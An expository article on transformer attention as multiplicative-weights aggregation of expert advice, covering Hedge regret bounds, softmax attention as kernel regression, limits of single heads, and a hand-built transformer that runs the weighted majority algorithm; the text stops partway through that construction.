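# Attention as weighted aggregation of expert advice: transformers as in-context learning algorithms

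## Expert advice, attention and in-context learning

The attention head is the characteristic component of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It scores a list of stored items against a query, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the items' contents. Theorists of online learning, the study of prediction when data arrive one piece at a time, have worked with a rule of the same form since the late 1980s. Their rule combines the forecasts of several experts, weighting each expert exponentially according to its past record. With the right scores, the two formulas are identical. Attention is therefore a natural place to look for an explanation of how transformers pick up a new task from their input alone. Many researchers suspect that they do this by running a learning algorithm.

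### The expert advice problem

An expert advice problem has $n$ experts and runs for $T$ rounds. In each round:

1. every expert announces a prediction, for instance whether it will rain tomorrow;
2. the learner reads the $n$ predictions and makes its own;
3. the outcome arrives, and the learner and every expert incur a loss.

For yes-or-no predictions the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. More generally it can be any number between 0 and 1. An expert may be a person, a weather model or a dumb rule that always predicts rain; the learner knows nothing about it except its record. The learner does get to see the whole record, including the losses of experts whose advice it ignored. (In the harder "bandit" version, which Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, also treats, the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked.)

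Nothing here requires the outcomes to follow a probability distribution. An adversary who knows the learner's method may choose them, and all the experts may be terrible, so no method can promise a small total loss. Theorists therefore measure the learner against the experts it had. Write $L_{i,T}$ for the total loss of expert $i$ over $T$ rounds and $H_T$ for the learner's. The regret is

$$R_T = H_T - \min_i L_{i,T},$$

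the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret, in the definition that Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, use, if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ on every sequence of losses, so that the average gap per round shrinks to nothing.

The term "no-regret" slightly overstates the guarantee. A no-regret learner's total regret can keep growing forever, and a learner with low regret can still predict badly if the experts are bad. Regret is also measured against a single fixed expert, so a learner with very low regret may do much worse than one that switched experts at the right times. But regret can also be negative, because a learner that mixes the experts' advice sometimes outperforms every one of them.

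### Multiplicative weights

The obvious strategy, called follow-the-leader, is to copy whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far. It works well, for example, when the losses are independent draws and one expert is better on average, because the leader then changes only finitely often and the regret stops growing. But *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple sequence on which it fails. One expert has losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round on, the leader is always the expert about to incur a loss of 1. After 1,000 rounds, follow-the-leader has lost about 1,000 and each expert about 500, so the regret is about 500.

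Multiplicative weights avoids this by never committing fully to the leader. It gives expert $i$ the weight

$$w_i = e^{-\eta L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta > 0$ is a learning rate. All weights start at 1. Since the exponential turns sums into products, a new loss $\ell_i$ simply multiplies the old weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, hence the name. If $x_i$ is expert $i$'s current prediction, the weighted vote is

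$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If four experts have total losses of 10, 12, 15 and 20 and $\eta = 0.1$, their normalized weights are about 0.36, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.13. Suppose the best and worst experts predict 1 and the middle two predict 0. Then $\hat p \approx 0.49$, and the weighted majority narrowly favors 0. With $\eta = 1$ and the same losses and predictions, the best expert has 88% of the weight and $\hat p \approx 0.88$, so the majority favors 1. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the rule becomes follow-the-leader.

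Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, worked out the case of binary predictions. Their deterministic algorithm adds up the weight behind 0 and the weight behind 1 and predicts whichever is larger, then multiplies the weight of each mistaken expert by a fixed factor below 1. (In their basic version it does so only after rounds in which the algorithm itself erred, but they note that their mistake bounds also hold if it updates every round, and then the weights are exactly those above.) With the factor set to ½ the analysis takes three lines. Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part leaves at most ¾ of the total. After $M$ mistakes the total is therefore at most $n(3/4)^M$. It is also at least $(1/2)^m$, the weight of a best expert with $m$ mistakes. Solving for $M$ gives

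$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

If the best of four experts errs 200 times in 1,000 rounds, the guarantee is about 487 mistakes, which is hardly better than guessing. A gentler factor lowers this bound, but the multiple of $m$ never falls below 2, and no deterministic learner can improve on 2 in the worst case. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and an adversary sets each outcome to the opposite of the learner's prediction. The learner is then wrong in every round, but the better of these two experts is wrong in at most half of them.

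Randomising the prediction removes the factor of two. Littlestone and Warmuth's randomised version predicts 1 with probability $\hat p$, which is equivalent to picking one expert with probability proportional to its weight and copying its prediction. If the adversary must fix the outcome before the random draw, the expected rate of mistakes can be made arbitrarily close to the best expert's.

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, then extended the rule beyond binary predictions. Their running example is a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends according to how well each has been betting. In each round, their algorithm, Hedge, chooses a distribution over $n$ options, each option incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and Hedge incurs the average of these losses weighted by its distribution. When the loss is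 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability that the randomised weighted majority algorithm errs, so a bound for Hedge also covers that case.

### The bound on Hedge's regret

The proof follows a single quantity, the sum of the weights. Let $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$ be that sum after round $t$, with $W_0 = n$, and let $p_{i,t} = e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}/W_{t-1}$ be the share of expert $i$ going into round $t$. One round changes the sum by the factor

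$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_i p_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}.$$

The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$ when $X$ is the loss of an expert drawn from the learner's own distribution. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, bounds such averages: if $X$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $\mu$, the average of $e^{-\eta X}$ is at most $e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2/8}$. Here $\mu$ is the learner's loss in round $t$. Multiplying the factors for all $T$ rounds and taking logarithms gives

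$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \le -\eta H_T + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

So if the learner does badly, the sum of weights must collapse. But it cannot collapse below the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is $L^*$:

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge \ln \frac{e^{-\eta L^*}}{n} = -\eta L^* - \ln n.$$

Put the two together, divide by $\eta$, and

$$R_T = H_T - L^* \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

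The $\ln n/\eta$ term accounts for not knowing at the start which expert is good, and a larger $\eta$ lowers it by shifting weight faster. But a larger $\eta$ also raises the $\eta T/8$ term, which comes from overreacting to individual rounds. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln n / T}$, where the bound becomes $\sqrt{(T \ln n)/2}$.

For $n = 4$ and $T = 1000$, the best learning rate is about 0.105. Each term is then about 13.2, so the regret is at most about 26, or 0.026 per round. If the best expert errs 200 times, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 226, compared with the 487 above. The regret bound depends considerably on $\eta$, rising to 126 at $\eta = 1$ and 140 at $\eta = 0.01$. It depends much less on the number of experts, which enters through a logarithm. With 4,000 experts instead of four, the bound at the best $\eta$ rises only to 64.

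Setting this $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can decrease the rate over time instead. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives a schedule, $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{(\ln n)/t}$, that keeps the regret below $\sqrt{T \ln n}$ at every $T$, about 37 in the example. He also explains why there is little room for improvement. If every loss is a fair coin flip, any algorithm has an expected loss of $T/2$, while the luckiest of the $n$ experts is expected to lose less by roughly $\sqrt{(T \ln n)/2}$ when $n$ and $T$ are large. This difference matches the Hedge bound, including its constant.

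### The same weights from a penalty

There is another route to these weights. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) chooses the distribution $p$ over experts that minimises past loss plus a penalty. Let the penalty be negative entropy, $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is smallest when $p$ is uniform and largest when all the weight sits on one expert:

$$\min_p \; \sum_i p_i L_i + \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

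Write $W = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$ and $p^*_i = e^{-\eta L_i}/W$. Because $L_i = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln (W p^*_i)$, the objective rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{\eta} \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p^*_i} \; - \; \frac{1}{\eta}\ln W.$$

The sum is the relative entropy between $p$ and $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they coincide, so the minimiser is $p^*$, the normalised multiplicative weights. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) states the equivalence in general, and Seldin sets a version with a non-uniform prior as an exercise. Without the penalty the minimiser is the current leader, so the entropy term protects the learner from the alternating sequence above. The equivalence matters for transformers because a theorem that some training objective leads to FTRL with this penalty also shows that it leads to multiplicative weights.

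De Rooij and colleagues point out that the weights are the experts' Bayesian posterior probabilities if each expert assigns probabilities to outcomes, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and $\eta = 1$. In other cases, $\eta$ is a free choice and the weights need not be posterior probabilities.

### Attention

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, symbols such as an expert's name) and keeps one vector for each position. An attention head applies three matrices to these vectors. At the position that needs information, $W_Q$ produces a query $q = W_Q h$. At every position $j$ that the head can read, $W_K$ produces a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and $W_V$ a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. The score of item $j$ is the dot product $s_j = q \cdot k_j$, which is large when query and key point the same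 way. Softmax attention returns

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta s_m}},$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the head takes a plain average, and as $\beta$ grows it comes close to copying the value of the top-scoring item. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$\sum_j s_j v_j.$$

The weights in linear attention can be negative and need not sum to one. Theorists like linear attention because it is much easier to analyse than softmax attention, but results about it do not automatically carry over to softmax.

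Heads do not work alone. A layer consists of several heads side by side, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The heads move information between positions, and the MLP computes on what has arrived. Neither overwrites the vector it works on. Leaving aside a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each part, a layer does this:

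$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h).$$

The running total is called the residual stream, and later layers read what earlier layers added to it. In language models, a mask also prevents each position from attending to later ones, so a head making a prediction has no access to the outcome.

Training sets the entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and the MLP. These entries are often called weights, but here we call them parameters to avoid confusion with the attention weights $a_j$. The parameters are fixed after training, while the attention weights still change with the input because they depend on the vectors $h_j$. This allows for in-context learning, which means adapting to a task from examples or feedback in the input without changing the parameters. In the standard case, the input is a list of labelled examples followed by an unlabelled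 one. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to feedback that arrives over many rounds, with the expert advice problem as one of its test cases. In that problem, a model has learned in context if it follows the better experts more closely in round 200 than in round 2 with no change to its parameters.

### Where the two formulas meet

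Now let the stored items be the experts, let the value of item $i$ be expert $i$'s prediction $x_i$, and suppose the score times the inverse temperature comes out as $-\eta L_i$. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_i e^{\beta s_i}\, v_i}{\sum_i e^{\beta s_i}}}_{\text{softmax attention}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}\, x_i}{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}}}_{\text{multiplicative weights}}.$$

For the four experts above, the scaled scores are −1.0, −1.2, −1.5 and −2.0, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.36, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.13. This step involves no approximation. A small additive change to a score multiplies its weight, which is why, as *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) observes, softmax and multiplicative updates are connected.

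Adding the same constant to every score leaves softmax unchanged, so a network can count an expert's successes instead of its mistakes and get the same weights. Adding a fixed bonus to one expert's score acts as prior trust in that expert. Linear attention does not produce the same weights as softmax because it uses the raw scores directly. With scores of $-\eta L_i$, the worst expert would get the weight with the largest absolute value, and that weight would be negative.

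The head outputs the average $\hat p$, and turning it into a decision is a separate step. Thresholding $\hat p$ at ½ gives the deterministic weighted majority algorithm, and predicting 1 with probability $\hat p$ gives the randomised one. The average can also serve as the prediction itself when the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is. Freund and Schapire show that the loss of the averaged prediction is then at most the average of the experts' losses, so the Hedge bound still applies.

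Any list of positive weights that sums to one can be written as normalised values of $e^{-\eta L_i}$, with the numbers $L_i$ found by taking logarithms. Every softmax head in every transformer therefore "aggregates experts" in a trivial sense, including heads that match a pronoun to its noun. The claim that attention aggregates expert advice has content only if the scores track the experts' actual losses, and the identity does not explain how they would come to do so.

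The network must compare each expert's past predictions with the outcomes, add up the mistakes, and encode the total so that it enters the query-key product. Earlier layers could recompute this total from the whole history in every round, but the computation would then grow with the square of the number of rounds. Alternatively, the network could keep a running total in a latent context token, a continuous vector that it writes at the end of one round and reads in the next. Anand and colleagues build a transformer that runs the weighted majority algorithm in this way. A third option is to keep the total in ordinary code. In *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026), a transformer reads statistics on each expert's recent losses and steers the updates of a conventional expert-weighting algorithm, but makes no predictions itself. That may well be a sensible design, but because the algorithm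 runs outside the transformer, we would learn little about in-context learning from its success.

The learning rate $\eta$ in an attention head depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors, which the parameters largely determine. A network with a fixed $\eta$ suits one horizon, and decreasing the rate over time, as Seldin's schedule does, requires additional mechanisms.

### Three claims to keep apart

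"Transformers implement multiplicative weights" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

It can mean that a transformer is able to represent the algorithm, in the sense that some setting of the parameters computes it. A construction, which is an explicit choice of parameters together with a proof that they work, proves this without any training. But it doesn't show that training would find those parameters. Transformers can represent many algorithms, most of which no training run will ever find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) accordingly treats what networks can express and what gradient-based training selects as separate questions with separate theories.

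A stronger claim is that the parameters with the lowest training loss, or the ones the optimiser reaches, compute the algorithm. The evidence for this is either a theorem about the training objective or a set of training runs, and in both cases the answer depends on the data. Suppose the training sequences come from experts with fixed, unknown accuracies. The Bayes predictor for that distribution then has the lowest expected loss, and it can treat the advice of a usually wrong expert as evidence for the opposite prediction. Multiplicative-weights algorithms such as Hedge can only reduce that expert's weight towards zero. Minimising loss on these sequences therefore favours a predictor other than Hedge, even if the network could easily implement Hedge.

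The last claim is that a particular trained model runs the algorithm. Low regret is weak evidence for this, since every no-regret algorithm has it. Matching predictions are better evidence, but only on inputs where the candidate algorithms disagree. When one expert leads the rest by fifty losses, follow-the-leader and Hedge at $\eta = 0.1$ or $\eta = 1$ all give practically the same vote. In the four-expert example, their votes are 1, 0.49 and 0.88, respectively.

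Researchers also examine the network's internal vectors, often with a linear probe, which is a linear map fitted to estimate some quantity from them (here, each expert's total loss). A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but not that the network uses it to weight the experts' predictions. To test that, a researcher has to alter the stored losses and check whether the network's prediction changes by the amount the algorithm requires.

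## How an attention head looks up and averages

The softmax formula has many uses besides weighing advice. How a head uses it depends on the inverse temperature and on what the head's scores measure.

### From a plain average to a lookup

Take a head that reads three items with scores 1, 0.5 and 0 and values 10, 4 and 1.

| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 5.00 |
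| 1 | 0.507, 0.307, 0.186 | 6.48 |
| 10 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 9.96 |

At $\beta = 0$ the scores make no difference. At $\beta = 10$ the head practically looks up the top item, but it never returns exactly 10, because an exponential is never zero and so the other items keep some weight. If several items tie for the top score, the output approaches their plain average as $\beta$ grows.

How sharp a lookup is depends on the lead of the items it should find. Suppose a head reads $i$ items, some of which are its targets. After multiplication by $\beta$, every target scores at least $m$ and every other item at most $m - D$. Then

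$$\text{weight off target} = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{off target}} e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta s_j}} \le \frac{i\, e^{m-D}}{e^{m}} = i\,e^{-D}.$$

The numerator has at most $i$ terms, each no larger than $e^{m-D}$, and the denominator includes the term for at least one target. Anand and colleagues use this margin bound to ensure that the heads of their hand-built transformer read from the right positions. In the example at $\beta = 10$, the margin is 5 and the bound is $3e^{-5} \approx 0.020$, about three times the actual stray weight. The output can then differ from the top item's value by at most the stray weight times the largest distance between two values. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that this error shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. In the example, the bound on the error is 0.18 and the actual error is 0.04.

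The margin needed grows slowly with the length of the input. *Sessa* (2026) proves that a margin of $\ln\frac{n-1}{\delta}$ is enough to put a share $1-\delta$ of the weight on one item out of $n$. For 99% of the weight, that is 5.3 with three items, 11.5 with a thousand and 18.4 with a million. A longer input does not itself raise the margin, though. With a margin of 5.3 over each of 999 competitors, the target gets only 17% of the weight. Training can raise the margin by lengthening the query and key vectors, since doubling both multiplies every score by four.

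### Labelled examples as stored items

Suppose the prompt contains labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and an unlabelled input $x$. Let each example be one item, with its input as the key and its label as the value, and let the scaled score be $w\, x_i \cdot x$ for some number $w > 0$. If all inputs have length 1, then $x_i \cdot x = 1 - \tfrac12\|x_i - x\|^2$. The constant factor $e^w$ cancels, and the head returns

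$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{w\, x_i\cdot x}}{\sum_i e^{w\, x_i \cdot x}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{-w\|x_i-x\|^2/2}}{\sum_i e^{-w\|x_i-x\|^2/2}}.$$

Statisticians have known the right-hand side since 1964 as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the simplest form of kernel regression. It predicts a weighted average of the known labels, with weights that decrease with distance according to a function called the kernel. Here the kernel is a Gaussian of width $1/\sqrt{w}$. In the terms of *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), the width is the square root of the softmax temperature.

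The head matches the Gaussian kernel only when the inputs have equal length. Otherwise a factor $e^{w\|x_i\|^2/2}$ remains, which favours long keys whatever the query is. The head then still performs kernel regression, but with the exponential of the dot product as its kernel, which is how *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes attention in general. Textbook kernel regression measures similarity by plain distance between inputs. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention instead learns its similarity measure from the labels. It can therefore learn to ignore features that don't matter.

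As $w$ grows, kernel regression turns into nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest example. With two examples at squared distances of 0.25 and 0.5 from the query, the closer one gets 50% of the weight at $w = 0$, 78% at $w = 10$ and 99.8% at $w = 50$. By the margin fact, the split depends on $w$ times half the gap in squared distance. The limit requires that the nearest example be unique or that any tied examples share a label. The head must also ignore the query's own position, which is at distance zero from itself and holds only a placeholder label.

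Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that gradient descent can reach this limit. They drew inputs uniformly from a sphere, gave them labels whose values were unrelated to the inputs, and trained a single softmax layer, with its value matrix frozen, to output the nearest example's label. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck, but from their chosen starting point the training dynamics reduce to two numbers, roughly the sharpness $w$ and the score of the query's own position, and the loss goes to zero. The trained layer also stays close to nearest-neighbour prediction on other data on the sphere, unless examples with a different label are almost as close as the nearest one. The result depends heavily on the starting point, which already strongly suppresses the query's own position, and they left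 random starting points for later research.

### How training sets the width of the window

Copying the nearest label works poorly when labels are noisy. Averaging over a wider window reduces the noise but includes examples whose true labels differ from the query's. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) worked out which width training favours for a single softmax head in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*. Each of their training tasks is a function with $n$ labelled examples in $d$ dimensions. The labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the functions have Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest rate at which they may change.

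A rough calculation, which uses estimates from Mokhtari (2024), in a talk also titled *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, gives the idea. A window of width $1/\sqrt w$ contains something like $n w^{-d/2}$ examples, so averaging their labels leaves a squared error of about $\sigma^2 w^{d/2}/n$ from noise. The true labels inside the window differ from the query's by up to about $L/\sqrt w$, which adds a squared error of up to $L^2/w$. The two errors balance at

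$$w \approx \left(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2/(d+2)}.$$

The theorem of Collins and colleagues is less precise but rigorous. For functions made of two linear pieces that meet at a kink, the $w$ that minimizes expected training loss lies between $\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ and $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$, where $\Lambda = nL^2/\sigma^2$, up to constants that depend only on $d$. Ignoring the constants, the range is 5.7 to 33 for $d = 5$, $n = 20$, $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, and 3.0 to 8.8 with ten times the noise. The best window is narrower when the function is steeper or there are more examples.

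Their experiments with a single trained head agree. The learned query-key matrix grew larger on steeper tasks. It grew more slowly with noisier labels and faster with more examples, and it behaved the same way on cosine functions, which the theorem does not cover. A head trained on straight-line functions also did well on cosines of the same steepness, while heads trained on cosines ten times steeper or flatter did badly on them. So the head had learned how fast labels change with distance, and very little about the shape of the functions.

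This requires softmax. In linear attention, the variant in which theorists have found heads that perform gradient descent, a larger $w$ multiplies every weight by the same factor, so there is no window to narrow. Collins and colleagues prove that linear attention's error on the kinked functions stays of order $L^2$ for any choice of parameters. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, reach a similar conclusion for infinitely long prompts drawn from several Gaussian clusters. In that setting, softmax attention matches linear attention on linear tasks and can also solve nonlinear ones by selecting the part of the context that suits the query.

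The window plays much the same role as the learning rate $\eta$ in Hedge. A head's parameters fix the window's width, so the head uses the same width for every prompt, even one with unusually noisy labels. The theorem also applies only to a single layer whose parameters minimise the loss.

### Words as experts

Attention already has an "expert" interpretation in the literature, and it is easy to confuse with expert advice. A mixture of experts is a design from the early 1990s in which several sub-models each make a prediction and a gate computes, from the current input, how much weight each one gets. Wibisono and Wang (2023), in *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, showed that a one-layer, one-head transformer that fills in a missing word is exactly such a model. The word at each position $j$ is an expert. It produces a score $f_j$ for every word in the vocabulary,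 and the prediction is

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_j \pi_j f_j\Big),$$

where the gate values $\pi_j$ are the attention weights. An older method, the continuous bag of words, also predicts a missing word from its neighbours but gives every neighbour within a fixed distance the same weight. Attention replaces those equal weights with weights that depend on the words and their positions.

The head averages the experts' scores *before* the final softmax, so the result is a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. An expert that gives a word a probability near zero can therefore pull the combined probability close to zero. No single expert can do this in weighted majority, which takes an ordinary average. More importantly, the gate, unlike weighted majority, does not measure how well a word has predicted anything before.

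Wibisono and Wang then applied the idea to in-context learning. Kernel regression assumes that each input is paired with its label, but ordinary text doesn't mark these pairs, so the model must work out which label belongs to which input. In *On the Role of Unstructured Training Data in Transformers' In-Context Learning Capabilities* (2023), they argue that softmax matters for this partly because of the mixture-of-experts equivalence. (A nearly identical abstract, *In-Context Learning on Unstructured Data*, omits "partly".) They also found a good deal of information about the pairings after the first attention layer. But an equivalence of formulas doesn't by itself explain why a model learns in context, and some in-context abilities don't need attention. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* proves that a continuous bag of words can learn to complete word analogies from word co-occurrence.

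### Recalling a word from the prompt

A sentence ending in "gives a book to" might continue with "Bob", if "to Bob" appeared earlier, or with "the", which often follows "to" in English. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies a simplified version of this prediction task. A trigger word appears somewhere in a sentence, followed by an answer word. The sentence ends with the trigger again, and the model must produce the answer.

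One head can solve this if each position's vector contains both its own word and the word before it. The head uses the previous word as the key and the current word as the value. The trigger at the end then matches the position just after its earlier occurrence, and the head returns the word there. Induction heads in trained language models do something similar. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang supply the previous word by hand and fix the matrices to this pattern, so training sets only one strength per trigger word. With linear attention, the loss then falls exponentially with the number of training steps, and the model can recall words that were never answers in training. In a noisy version of the task, a generic word such as "the" sometimes replaces the answer. The model can still reach the lowest possible loss, with attention favouring the answer and a feed-forward layer favouring the generic word.

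Their experiments show that training doesn't necessarily find this construction. When they trained all the matrices freely, several models fitted the training task perfectly, but none could recall new answer words. Training only the query-key matrix from scratch, with everything else fixed to the ideal pattern, also failed to produce this ability. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies a harder task, in which the examples reveal only a relation and the model has to recall the answer from memory. It proves that fine-tuning finds the relation, but again for a simplified network with a specially built memory.

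### Two meanings of "expert"

An expert in an attention head can be a past example or a named adviser. Suppose a head predicts whether it will rain tomorrow. It could treat earlier days as experts, weight each by how much its weather resembled today's, and average what happened next. Or it could treat four forecasters as experts, weight each by past accuracy, and average their forecasts for tomorrow. Both methods compute a weighted average, but only the second requires a running score of each expert's accuracy.

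An earlier day's score is the dot product of two existing vectors, one for that day and one for today. Adding a hundred days to the prompt may shrink that day's share of the weight, but it doesn't change the score. A forecaster's score, by contrast, is a total over all past rounds. No single past item contains it, and it changes after every outcome, so the network has to store the total or keep recomputing it. In the design by Anand and colleagues, a forecaster's key is little more than its name. The query holds every forecaster's running log-weight, and the dot product selects the one that matches the key.

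In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, the experts are earlier tokens, and hidden weights determine how much each one influences the next token. The transformer has to estimate these weights from the sequence because it can't infer them from similarity alone.

An attention head could make predictions from expert advice without scoring any expert. Each past round is an item whose key is the full pattern of advice and whose value is the outcome. The head averages the outcomes of rounds in which the experts said roughly what they are saying now. Four yes-or-no experts have only 16 possible patterns, so after 200 rounds each pattern has occurred about 12 times on average, and the method may work quite well if the experts' accuracies are stable. With 20 experts there are about a million patterns, so most past rounds match the current one only in part, and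 a fixed similarity measure cannot favour the rounds in which the *good* experts said what they are saying now. An experiment with only a few experts is therefore a poor test of whether a transformer tracks how accurate each one has been.

### What one head cannot do

Because softmax weights are positive and sum to one, a head's output always lies in the convex hull of its values, the set of all their weighted averages. If the labels in the prompt are 1, 2 and 3, kernel regression never predicts 4, however clear the trend is. A head also can't combine the best parts of different items. From the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) it can make (½, ½) but never (1, 1). *Free Energy Mixer* (2026) proves this limit in general. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) points out that a head also has difficulty returning nothing. Since its weights must sum to one, it needs values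 that cancel or an item whose value is zero.

An average of good answers can be a bad answer. If one value means "steer left around the tree" and another means "steer right", their average means "go straight", which hits the tree. *Settling* (2026) makes this point about a single head whose average is the final answer. It adds that the point does not extend to whole transformers, because later layers can turn the average into a valid choice.

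A single head, like Hedge, has no negative weights, so it cannot reverse the vote of an adviser who is usually wrong, but two heads together can. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found that heads trained together on linear regression split into a positive and a negative group. A short calculation suggests why this helps. For small $w$, a head with scaled scores $w s_i$ gives item $i$ a weight of about $\frac1n\big(1 + w(s_i - \bar s)\big)$, where $\bar s$ is the mean score. Subtracting the output of a second head with scores $-w s_i$ gives a combined weight of about $\frac{2w}{n}(s_i - \bar s)$, which is negative for every item that scores below the mean. The pair behaves like linear attention with the mean score removed.

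For expert advice, the most important limit of an attention head is that it returns averages, while Hedge uses sums. Three mistakes in ten rounds and 300 in 1,000 both average 0.3. A head can recover a sum if something multiplies its output by the number of items, and one head in the construction by Anand and colleagues does this across the $n$ experts within a round. This works because $n$ is fixed, but the number of rounds grows. If a network scored each expert by a constant times its average loss over the history, two experts with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3 would have the same ratio of weights after 1,000 rounds as after ten. Under Hedge with $\eta = 0.1$, the ratio grows from about 1.1 to about 22,000.

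## A transformer built by hand to run the weighted majority algorithm

A transformer that runs Hedge has to store its sums somewhere, because its attention heads only return averages. Anand and colleagues store them in a latent context token, which carries over from one round to the next, and give every matrix of a two-layer network that uses this token to run the weighted majority algorithm. They also prove that, with perfectly sharp attention, the network's output equals the weighted vote $\hat p$ in every round, for any expert predictions and outcomes.

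Standard language models have no such token. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) explains that the next input in ordinary decoding is always the embedding of a discrete token, whereas the Coconut method feeds the model's last hidden vector straight back in. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with such continuous steps can work out which nodes of a graph are reachable from a starting node. A single vector can mix the embeddings of many nodes and so follow many paths at once, while a discrete token would force the model to pick one. Anand and colleagues mix the embeddings of experts in the same way, except that the size of each coefficient now matters too.

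### One round as a list of tokens

Each round is a sequence of $4n+4$ positions. With three experts there are 16.

| Position | Token | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | latent context token | holds the running totals |
| 2–7 | each expert's name, then its prediction | the advice |
| 8 | prediction query | the vote appears here |
| 9 | outcome | feedback |
| 10–15 | each expert's name, then its loss (0 or 1) | feedback |
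| 16 | update query | the update appears here |

The network processes one round at a time and has no access to the tokens of earlier rounds, so all its information about the experts' records must come from position 1.

The vector at each position has three blocks. An identity block of $n+6$ entries marks which token it is: one of the $n$ names, a 0 or 1 for predictions and outcomes, a loss of 0 or 1, or one of the two queries. A position block of $4n+4$ entries marks the token's position in the sequence. The last block is a buffer of $n+6$ entries, used as workspace, that starts empty at every position except position 1. The total width is $6n+16$, or 34 with three experts. The token and position embeddings are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and a dot product of zero with all the others.

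At the start of round $t$, the buffer at position 1 holds the state

$$z_t = \sum_i \lambda_{i,t}\, u_i, \qquad \lambda_{i,t} = \eta\, c_{i,t},$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of expert $i$ and $c_{i,t}$ is the number of rounds so far in which expert $i$ was right. Because the embeddings are orthonormal, the dot product $u_i \cdot z_t$ recovers $\lambda_{i,t}$ exactly, however many experts share the vector. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) lower an expert's weight after a loss, whereas this network raises it after a success, which gives the same weights after softmax.

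### From the stored totals to the vote

A head in Layer 1 fetches the state. Its score for a query at position $j$ and a key at position $k$ is

$$\beta\,\mathbb 1[k=j] \;+\; 2\beta\,\mathbb 1[\,j \text{ is the prediction query and } k=1\,].$$

As $\beta$ grows, the prediction query attends only to position 1 and every other position attends only to itself. The head's value matrix passes on nothing except the expert directions of the buffer. These are empty everywhere but at position 1, so the prediction query receives $z_t$ and the later tokens receive nothing. (Position 1 gets a second copy of its own content, which no later step uses.)

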